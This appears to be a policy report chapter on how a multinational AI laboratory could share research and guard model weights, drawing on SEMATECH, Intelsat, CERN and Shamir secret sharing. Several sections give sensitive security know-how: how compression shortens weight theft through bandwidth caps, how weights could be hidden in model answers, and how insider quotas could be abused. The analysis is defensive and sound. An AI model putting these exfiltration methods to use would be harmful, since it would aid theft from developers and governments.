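The American chip industry avoided part of this problem by choosing carefully what to share. In 1987 and 1988, 14 chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to help them catch up with Japan. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget. Flamm and Wang recount in *SEMATECH Revisited* that its aim was fairly clear but its direction "zigged and zagged" in the early years. SEMATECH admitted only American companies, and in 1988 turned away Japan's NEC, which had a factory in the United States.

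SEMATECH's members argued over whether to work on process technology, meaning the detailed recipes for making chips, or on the machines that carry them out. They chose the machines in 1989, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The firms competed on their recipes and were reluctant to show them to one another. They also had little practice at cooperating. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told the National Academies that the industry before SEMATECH had consisted of many very independent companies. Better machines were easier to share because the members already bought their machines from outside suppliers.

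Secrecy was one reason for the choice, and the suppliers' serious trouble was another. In 1979 the nine largest makers of chip equipment were all American, but by 1989 only four of the top ten were, according to the American government's audit office (GAO, 1990). The American share of world sales of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, had fallen from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent. In June 1990 SEMATECH's members agreed to work more closely with their main suppliers.

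Moore also said that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers as American plants did in the same time with the same equipment. Much of Japan's lead must therefore have been in knowing how to run a plant, and SEMATECH's members preferred to keep that kind of knowledge to themselves.

How much did the consortium achieve? The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress*, which covers 1989, found "substantive gains" in relations between chipmakers and suppliers and recommended another $100 million of federal money. That was an early verdict from a body that advised on the government's own programme. Flamm and Wang count only three earlier studies with any claim to rigour:

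- Link, Teece and Finan calculated the members' return on a sample of projects finished by April 1993. They did not measure the effect on the companies' own research budgets.
- Irwin and Klenow compared chip firms' research spending, relative to sales, from 1971 to 1993. Members spent slightly less than they otherwise would have, though the result was only marginally significant.
- Horrigan looked at share prices after SEMATECH's technical announcements. They rose strongly for members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but barely moved for pure chipmakers such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to gain as well, which suggests that the benefits leaked.

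Lower spending by members may simply reflect less duplicated research. If one shared dollar replaces a dollar of identical research at each of *N* companies, total spending falls by *N* − 1 dollars without any loss of knowledge. With 14 members, each dollar spent jointly saves $13. Irwin and Klenow interpret their result as this kind of saving. Flamm and Wang object that shared projects may add to private ones instead of replacing them. Two firms that split the cost of preliminary work might both go on to projects that neither could have afforded alone, and total spending could then rise.

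Perhaps the best evidence that the consortium was useful is that its members kept paying for it. Three left in 1992, but after federal funding ended in 1996, the remaining members put in more than they had before.

Flamm and Wang also review economic models that compare ways of organising joint research. In these models, a joint venture produces the smallest amount of useful research when each firm decides for itself how much to put in, because each is tempted to rely on the others' contributions. It produces the most when the firms commit to their contributions together. The models deal with money and fit SEMATECH only loosely, but the temptation is surely stronger with know-how, because a firm can hide what it holds back. So the members of an AI laboratory should list the methods they will contribute before they sign.

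They could also copy SEMATECH and share the equivalent of machines: data centres, training software, safety tests and security. This would suit a consortium whose members each train their own models. The choice is harder for a laboratory that trains one frontier model jointly, because it needs some member's best training methods and its model could outsell the members' own. SEMATECH never had to make a chip that posed that risk.

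### Intelsat: a shared system with licensed inventions

Intelsat's members jointly owned and ran a working satellite system. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone, but wanted allies and developing countries to take part, partly to gain influence in the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States signed interim agreements in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company created under a 1962 US law, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. The first went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

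The United States dominated Intelsat at first. The 1964 treaty (FCDO, 1966) gave COMSAT, the American member, a quota of 61.0 percent, against 8.4 percent for Britain and 6.1 percent each for France and West Germany. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

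Under the 1964 treaty, Intelsat's members could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but only to build and run equipment for its satellites. The rule excluded launchers, which were the most sensitive technology because rockets that launch satellites can also carry warheads. These terms were narrower than the "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" that Forethought lists among the benefits of joining. The rules of 1971, which the Government of Malta publishes in full, were broader.

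| Use of knowledge | 1964 rules | 1971 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions from contract work, for Intelsat's own satellites | Free to members and to people and firms in their countries | The same, and for ground stations that work with the satellites |
| Those inventions, for other purposes | Not allowed under the standard terms | Allowed on fair terms agreed with the owner |
| Inventions the contractor already had | On fair terms, where needed to use the new ones | The same, if the contractor has the right to license them |

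Under the 1971 rules, Intelsat took only the rights it needed and had to treat all members alike, while contractors kept ownership of what they invented. The American draft of January 1969, reprinted in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, was more restrictive. It would have let the governing body set the terms for other uses and refuse any use that conflicted with Intelsat's aims. The final text left the terms to the user and the inventor.

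Non-American members could therefore see how the satellites worked and build parts for them, and from 1973 they could buy the right to do more. Firms outside the United States received 0.9 percent of the contract for the second series of satellites, 6.5 percent for the third and 35 percent for the fourth. The information rules don't explain all of this growth. The same American papers also cite European efforts to catch up, partnerships with American manufacturers and "considerable bending" of the rule that contracts go to the best bid. European participation added an estimated $4.4 million to the fourth series, about 8 percent of its price, and members with no space industry, such as Indonesia, complained about paying for it.

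The agreement in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) made the management contractor responsible for advising on inventions and arranging licences. Until 1979 that contractor was COMSAT, the largest member's own company. This weakness would matter more in AI, so an AI laboratory should give the job to staff who don't answer to any member.

The other weakness is the licence limited to one purpose. It works for satellites because people notice when a firm builds one from somebody else's design. A firm that uses a training trick in its own model is much harder to catch. Intelsat also told members, on request, what inventions existed and their general nature. An AI laboratory could keep a similar catalogue, but only for its more complicated methods, since a one-line description of a simple insight may reveal all of it.

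### A court for the robbed contributor

If the laboratory is a treaty organisation and its staff pass a company's background to a rival, the laboratory could claim immunity when the company sues in the host country. The kind of immunity that protects CERN from political pressure would then block a valid claim by the company.

The scope of immunity varies. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the general American statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which doesn't cover their commercial activities. A founding treaty can grant broader immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from claims by two contract workers, partly because the workers had other reasonable ways to pursue those claims. A laboratory that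 offered no alternative would have a weaker claim to immunity, but a company suing it might spend years establishing that.

Immunity from lawsuits is optional for an international organisation, as Intelsat's early history shows. President Johnson's executive order on Intelsat's interim committee withheld the usual immunity, and COMSAT had none in the United States. The American delegation also proposed no immunity from civil proceedings for the permanent organisation. A shared laboratory could similarly waive its immunity for claims about members' secrets. Members may resist this because the host country's judges would then rule on the host's own laboratory.

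Arbitration keeps disputes out of the host's courts. Under the 1971 agreements, legal disputes between Intelsat and its members went to a tribunal of three, and the assembly of member states chose the panel that supplied the tribunals' presidents. Disputes that arose after a member had left also had to go to arbitration, but they went to this tribunal only if both sides agreed. A former member and its old partners may not agree on a tribunal, so a shared laboratory should name one in advance.

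An arbitration clause for trade secrets also needs some details that satellites didn't require:

- An emergency arbitrator who can order people to stop using a secret within days, because an award two years later comes too late.
- A waiver that covers enforcement as well as the case itself. Otherwise the company may win and find that the laboratory's bank account is still immune.
- A duty on the laboratory to give evidence elsewhere. Arbitrators have no power over a rival firm that never agreed to arbitrate, and when the company sues that firm in an ordinary court, the proof may lie in the laboratory's protected archives.

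Someone also has to compensate a member whose secrets leak. If Intelsat lost a claim that its insurance and other arrangements didn't fully cover, its members had to make up the difference in proportion to their investment. Under that rule, if a laboratory owed €500 million and had €100 million of insurance, a member with a 20 percent share would pay €80 million. This would compensate the victim and give every member a reason to care about the security of the others' secrets.

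### Who sets the rules and who enforces them

The agreement must also say who decides which rules apply inside the building and who may enter it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers this for a laboratory run as a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. The United States would make the main decisions and inform or consult its allies. Belfield expects this arrangement to be less secure than a purely American project but more secure than a private company.

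There is a good case for having the United States guard the shared facility. It already shares sensitive intelligence with close allies, and one security service with clear authority can act faster than a committee. But the allies would be keeping their best methods in a building that another country guards. If American officials decided that a British researcher was a risk, they could exclude her, and Britain would have little way to tell whether the concern was real or a pretext. Belfield himself recalls that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project their research and some of their scientists, then had no say in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

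Belfield replies that allies would have leverage because the United States needs their chips, machines, energy and talent. They could withdraw or even start a rival project, though he admits that a rival project is very much a second-best option. The leverage is also uneven. The Netherlands supplies machines that chipmakers will need again next year, so its threat to stop supplying them has force. A member that mainly contributes methods has much less leverage once it has explained them, which was roughly Britain's position in 1945.

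The allies could accept American guards and still ask for a say in the rules. A council of members could set the security level and approve changes to it, while the host's staff enforced it from day to day. The host could suspend anyone at once, but a small joint panel would have to hear the evidence and confirm the suspension within, say, ten days. This would slow the host down a little, but it would stop the host from using security as an excuse to push members out one researcher at a time.

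### Leaving

Intelsat's withdrawal rules were mainly about money. Under the 1964 rules, a member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including its share of contracts already signed. The withdrawal article didn't mention returning technical information. When the permanent organisation replaced the interim one, partners that didn't join received payment for their stake and kept any acquired rights for which they hadn't been compensated.

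After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status, and in December 2023 it confirmed that CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia would end on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory. Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay, because the decision was based on employer, not nationality. CERN could close accounts and cancel badges, but the departing physicists still knew how to build and run its detectors.

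This did CERN little harm, since it publishes its results anyway, and it could safely give nearly a year's notice. A laboratory with secret weights could not, because a departing member would have months to copy whatever it could still reach. Even Intelsat's three months would be too long. The agreement should end access to weights and unpublished methods on the day either side gives notice, while provisions on payments, confidentiality and arbitration continue for years.

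The laboratory can also demand that the departing member destroy its copies and certify that it has done so. The certificate is useful in court if a copy turns up later, but it proves very little when it is signed, because nobody can show that no copy remains.

The passage of time partly protects a laboratory's secrets after a member leaves. What the member's researchers remember loses value fairly quickly, provided the laboratory keeps making discoveries and has actually stopped sharing them with its former partner. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a former member that had made no progress would need eight times as much computing power as the laboratory to get the same result. But the former member will make some progress of its own, and some basic insights stay useful for a decade.

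## Keeping the weights in few places and limiting how fast they can leave

A shared laboratory has good reason to keep the weights in one or two places and let members use them from there. If members never have their own copies, the laboratory doesn't have to trust them to delete the weights when they leave. Encryption, isolation and limits on outgoing data are also much easier to get right on a few machines than on many.

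### Central storage and encryption

At RAND's level 3, a laboratory may keep separate copies of the weights for training, research and answering users, but researchers can't make others. Each new copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people can make one. The machines that hold weights or keys do no other work, and a cloud provider can't rent space on them to anyone else.

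These rules prevent stray copies, such as one a researcher made for an experiment and left on a poorly protected server. They stop working if the laboratory keeps granting exceptions. A shared laboratory will face pressure to grant them, because a member that pays a seventh of the budget will expect approval when it asks for a temporary copy.

If the stored weights are encrypted, a thief who steals the disk can't read them without the key. Encrypting the weights whenever they travel between machines also protects them from someone who taps the cable. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They still consider it an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

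Neither kind of encryption protects the weights while the model is running on an ordinary chip, because the chip has to decrypt them before it can multiply by them. An attacker who controls the machine then can copy them in readable form. The key is another weak point, since it is only 32 bytes long and anyone who has it can decrypt every stolen copy.

### The weight enclave

A weight enclave limits the number of places where an attacker could exploit that gap. It is a small, isolated group of machines, the only ones allowed to hold decrypted weights. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the enclave sits inside a larger research network that has no connection to the outside world. Researchers use the larger network to write code and try out ideas on weaker models. They use the enclave only for work that needs the weights themselves: training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular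 purpose), answering queries and studying the model's internals. The enclave runs only programs that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed.

The enclave contains as little software as possible because AI software is unusually insecure. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, explained that common training tools depend on a huge number of other programs, and that some of their makers warn against using them in secure environments. A flaw in any of these programs could give an attacker control of the machine. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review, so the laboratory would have to work hard to secure them or write its own. Its researchers would lose familiar tools and have to wait for approval of every change to a program. The enclave would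 still fail if a careless or dishonest reviewer signed a harmful program.

Cutting the network connection stops remote attackers, but people can still carry infected devices inside. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that staff regularly plug in USB sticks they find in the car park, and that this has happened at several American nuclear sites. Attackers outside the building can also learn something from a computer's power use, heat and timing, which all depend on what it is calculating. These side channels usually carry little data, so they threaten a 32-byte key far more than a terabyte of weights.

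The enclave also limits how members can train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one building and forbid network links between enclaves, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. They concede that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. A speculative alternative is for sites to exchange their updates by courier once a day. With current methods, a consortium probably can't have this level of protection if it wants a data centre in every member country, all training the same model.

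### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. The chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the operator's software, can't read. The chip can also prove what code it is running by signing a report on its software with a secret identity key built in by the manufacturer. The laboratory checks the report against its list of approved programs and sends the encrypted weights only if the software is on the list. RAND adds that the key protecting the weights should be created inside the protected area and never leave it, and that the approved code should output only the model's answers.

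Confidential computing would be especially useful to a shared laboratory, because members could check from another country that the host was running the agreed code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though they disagreed about much else at the higher security levels.

The chips' security is weakest against the host, because they lack protection against physical attacks and the host keeps them in its own building. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that erase their secrets when they detect tampering. Members must also trust the manufacturer, since anyone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every protection built on it.

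An attacker who controls the surrounding machine may also be able to run approved operations in an unintended order that leaks data, even though no single operation would leak it alone. Thiergart and colleagues found no defence against this in current products, but they see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip checks the sequence of tasks. The laboratory could instead allow only large blocks of code that it has verified to be safe in combination. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

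### A cap on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data physically limits how many bits per second can leave the enclave, for example by using a cable that can't carry more. It is meant to work even if every other defence has failed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

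The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. At 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Copying a one-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second takes about 93 days. For security level 4, RAND suggests a much lower limit of roughly 5 percent of the size of the weights per year across all connections. For the same model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so an exact copy would take 20 years. The average speed would be about 13,000 bits per second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem.

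Thieves don't need an exact copy, though. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a small model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After a little retraining, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6 percent lower. A thief can afford that retraining because it costs a tiny fraction of what training from scratch would. The table applies these results to a model with a trillion weights, which takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per weight.

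| Bits per weight | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the original file) | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4 (common in ordinary use) | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| 1.15 (achieved on a small model) | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 3 months |

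The evidence for the last row is weak. Brown and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion weights could shrink to 0.1 bits per weight with almost no change in the weights, but this doesn't show that the model still works. When they compressed a model with seven billion weights to 1.52 bits per weight and retrained it only briefly, it scored 48.5 percent on the knowledge test, well below its usual score. The third row is a sensible planning assumption, and the fourth is a reason to leave a margin.

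A shorter transfer also gives the defenders less time to notice it. Suppose they have a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. The thief's chance of finishing a 93-day transfer unnoticed is 0.99<sup>93</sup>, or about 39 percent. If compression cuts the transfer to 13 days, the chance rises to about 88 percent.

To set the cap, the members can choose how long the weights must stay safe and divide their smallest plausible size by that time. RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. A one-terabyte model that must stay safe for five years would therefore have a cap of 100 gigabytes over that period, or about 5,000 bits per second. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled on a figure for level 5.

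RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. Some thought the limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would do severe harm without stopping theft. The answer probably depends on what the laboratory does. English text takes about six bytes per word, so 20 gigabytes a year would give each of 1,000 researchers about 13,000 words every working day, more than most people would want to read. But AI agents that write code all day would soon use up the allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest running data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning from each answer before it leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the strongest model only answer questions from a weaker model, using a few bits, and that the weaker model write the full text, which wouldn't count towards the cap.

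Allowances for individual researchers need particular care in a shared laboratory. One of RAND's options for level 3 gives up to 50 people a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte each for results from their own code. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes this way, but all 50 together would need two months. A conspiracy of that size is hard to imagine in a company, but a member government that had seconded ten of the researchers could instruct them to take the data, and they would finish in ten months. The laboratory should therefore set quotas for each member as well as for each person. If it has several enclaves, it should also count their output together, because a thief could take a different part of the weights file from each.

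The cap does not protect insights. The 63-character finding about model size and training data is 504 bits long, so sending it at 5,000 bits per second would take a tenth of a second. Even a training pipeline of 30,000 lines, at 40 characters per line, would take only about half an hour. The cap also does not affect a researcher who walks out with a drive or remembers the method.

### Weights hidden in answers

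A laboratory that serves many outside users can't keep its cap this low, because it may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controlled one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, where a filter looking for long strings of numbers would miss them. Anthropic, which serves the public, introduced its limits on outgoing bandwidth alongside its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025).

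*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model wrote each answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number. A second, isolated machine with the same starting number can rerun the model and check whether it chooses the same words. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a few honest answers won't match exactly, and a thief can hide data only in that small variation.

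On a model with 30 billion weights, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with false alarms below 1 percent. For a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte a day, it would extend a theft from about one day to more than 200. If the thief first compressed the weights to 144 gigabytes, however, the theft would take about 29 days at 5 gigabytes of hidden data a day. The check therefore gives the security team weeks instead of a day to find the attacker, but it doesn't replace a low cap.

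### Three ways to serve members

Members who want to use the model can receive copies for their own sites, work remotely on one central copy, or send it queries.

| | Copies at each site | Remote use of a central copy | Query-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Each member runs the weights in its own data centre | Researchers run approved code next to the weights, and only the results leave | Members send text and receive text |
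| Research it permits | Anything, including rebuilding the model | Fine-tuning, testing, and studying internals with tools inside the enclave | Testing behaviour and building applications |
| Main leak | The whole file, from the weakest site | Data up to the cap, or more if the interface has a flaw | The model's abilities, through its answers |
| If the host cuts access | Members keep working | Members lose everything at once | Members lose everything at once |

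The hardest work to do remotely is interpretability, which studies what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its answers. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives the user full access to the weights, which its level 3 forbids. The results can also be enormous. A hypothetical model with 100 layers that produces 16,000 numbers per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes per number, would generate 3.2 megabytes per token. A researcher with a quota of 1 gigabyte a month could therefore export the model's internal activity for about 230 words.

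The practical answer is to run the analysis where the data is kept. The researcher submits a program that examines millions of words inside the enclave and returns a few pages of results. This is slower, because she can't explore freely on her own computer and may wait days for a reviewer to sign her code. For work that needs complete freedom, RAND would allow up to 50 people to use the weights directly in a sealed room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Nevo warned Rodriguez and Harris that even 50 people with full read access is a lot, because if each had a 98 percent chance of not leaking the weights, the chance that none of them would leak them is only 37 percent. Preventing theft therefore has to depend mainly on the room's security rather than on trust in the researchers.

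Fine-tuning is easier to offer safely. RAND describes an interface with two functions: one runs data through the model and returns the final result, and the other carries corrections back through it. A trusted researcher can use these to adapt the model without reading the weights. Designers must still be careful about which other functions they allow. Even if a function returned only one weight per call, a user could copy the model by calling it a trillion times.

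Most members' staff need only query access, because they want to use the model rather than study its internals. A sensible arrangement would limit them to queries, let a smaller group of researchers work with the model remotely, and allow copies at members' sites only for older models whose loss would matter less. This keeps the newest weights in one place, but the laboratory would have to protect members in some other way against being cut off by the host.

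The laboratory could put a different hidden mark in the weights of each copy it gives to members, so that it could tell whose copy had leaked. Brown and colleagues tested such marks and found that they required few resources and were reasonably robust. Members might also take better care of a copy that others could trace to them, though the mark wouldn't prevent theft.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

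Three American laboratories already share a company's model on one machine. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to put o1, or another of its o-series reasoning models, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research, including work on how plutonium ages. A nearly identical announcement from NNSA (2025), the government agency that oversees the three laboratories, mentioned only "o-series" models.

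The arrangement combines two of the ways to serve members. OpenAI allowed a copy of its weights onto a machine in a government facility, but the three laboratories share that machine instead of receiving a copy each. OpenAI also said that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment, that the partners would carefully review proposed uses, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

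In their announcements, neither OpenAI nor the government bodies explained who holds the keys to the weights, whether the chips keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, or whether laboratory staff can copy the file. They also didn't say whether OpenAI can withdraw the model or inspect the machine. A classified network protects strongly against outsiders, but how well OpenAI is protected against its host depends on these details.

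Venado is therefore encouraging evidence that a frontier company will put its weights in someone else's secure building, but weaker evidence that one would do so at a multinational laboratory. All three users belong to one government with one clearance system, and OpenAI is an American company that can sue in American courts. A French company would find it much harder to decide whether to put its weights on the same network.

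### Distillation

People who can only query a model can still extract something valuable from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies legitimately do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that does it without permission doesn't need access to the weights, so encryption and enclaves can't stop it.

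The cap doesn't help much either. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, or 4.5 gigabytes of text. A laboratory with a cap of 20 gigabytes a year could send out more than four billion tokens, and even more with compression.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies sent their requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked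 them.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made a similar accusation in April. China rejected the September advisory. Its embassy in Washington called the US statements about distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning complained of "unfounded accusations", according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026), a reprint of a CNN story. CNN had asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment, but the story includes no reply from any of the six companies.

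The general accusation is plausible, since American companies have reported the same behaviour from their own records, but some details are doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries typically perform much worse than the original. Distillation probably saves a rival a good deal of time and money without giving it an equal model, so it is a serious leak but a smaller one than theft of the weights.

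Distillation is also hard to detect. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that companies compare records with each other and with cloud providers, watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that such technical defences won't deter Chinese laboratories and that the government has to act. The US Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions.

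A shared laboratory has an advantage over a public service because it knows who its users are. It can give each member a token allowance, log their queries, and forbid them in the founding agreement to train other models on the answers. It still has to protect the accounts. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained an access key and used Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, outside their assigned work. They had access for about two weeks, The Next Web reports, although nobody took any weights.

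The laboratory should be wary of changing the answers it gives to suspected distillers. A member's researchers may send a million questions to test the model's safety, and altered answers would ruin their results without their knowing it. It would be better to limit queries openly and ask for an explanation when a member wants more.

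## Splitting control so that no member can take the weights alone

A host that holds the only usable copy of the weights can shut the other members out. Enclaves and encryption do little to prevent this, because the host runs them. Members can instead split control, so that several of them must act together before anyone can use the weights. The most detailed plan of this kind is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

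### The Forethought proposal

The project would have nine founding states. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The plan guards against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists in two ways:

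- The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six.
- The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut the data centres off.

The United States would still control most decisions, because it would have 52 percent of the votes and ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought argues that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions should secure most of the benefits of an international project while keeping it acceptable to the United States.

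The author calls the note a work in progress and its specifics "almost certainly off-base", and proposes the split encryption only "if technically feasible". In the footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author adds that the United States might well refuse the shut-off switches, and reports having become more hesitant about the whole idea.

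The plan's voting rule and its decryption rule also conflict. The other members cannot reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States, so it can veto any major decision. But six of the other eight founders could together decrypt the weights without it. A threshold scheme can enforce either rule, so the founders would have to decide which one they want.

### How a threshold scheme works

Forethought suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine states with a threshold of six would need 126 locks, and each state would hold 56 keys.

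Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve. In the simplest case, any two of three members can recover a secret number, and the curve is a straight line. Say the secret is 5. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x,

using arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Each member receives the height at another point:

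- f(1) = 8
- f(2) = 11, which becomes 0
- f(3) = 14, which becomes 3

Two points determine a line. Between the first two members' points, the height goes from 8 to 0 as x increases by 1, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret. The other pairs get the same answer.

Without another share, the first member knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, 0 with a slope of 8, or 10 with a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely and a faster computer wouldn't help the member narrow them down.

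For a threshold of six, the computer draws a curve with five random coefficients instead of one:

f(x) = K + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>3</sub>x<sup>3</sup> + a<sub>4</sub>x<sup>4</sup> + a<sub>5</sub>x<sup>5</sup>

Six points determine this curve, but five leave every value of K possible. In practice, K would be the 32-byte key that decrypts the weights, and the computer would replace 11 with a prime larger than any such key. The laboratory should split the key rather than the weights, because each share is about as long as the secret. Nine shares of the key would take up about 300 bytes, compared with nine terabytes for nine shares of a one-terabyte file.

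### Six keys out of nine

With nine members and a threshold of six, the host can't decrypt the stored weights without five other members. Any four members can block decryption by withholding their shares, since that leaves only five. Any six of the eight other members can decrypt the weights without the host.

If the United States insisted on keeping its veto, the founders could give it extra shares, as Shamir suggested for company presidents. For example, it could hold four shares and the other eight founders one each, with nine of the twelve needed for decryption. The other eight would then be one share short without the United States. The United States would need five partners, so any four of the others could block decryption. This would match the plan's voting rule among the founders, but it would also let the host prevent the model from being restarted anywhere else.

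Equal shares prevent that kind of lockout. Each member can keep a copy of the encrypted file in its own country, where it is useless to a thief who lacks the key. If the host shuts the others out, six of them can decrypt their copy and run the model in another country, provided they have enough chips there. Belfield suggests the more direct approach of sending usable weights to licensed bodies in each member state. That also prevents a lockout, but every recipient could keep the model for itself.

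A dishonest host could hand out files full of random numbers. The members would find out only when they tried to use a file, so they should occasionally restore a copy at a second site and check that the model works.

The threshold also has to allow for accidents. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three shares to read the result. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to annul the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). According to heise online's *WTF*, two of three shares will be enough in future. If each of nine states had a one-in-ten chance of losing its share, a rule that required all nine shares would fail 61 percent of the time, while one that required any six would fail less than 1 percent of the time.

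Shamir's method also lets the holders replace their shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve through the same secret. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a spy who steals three shares this year and three next year can't combine them if the members replaced theirs in between. When a member leaves, the others should encrypt the weights under a new key, in case some of them kept old shares that could be combined with the departed member's.

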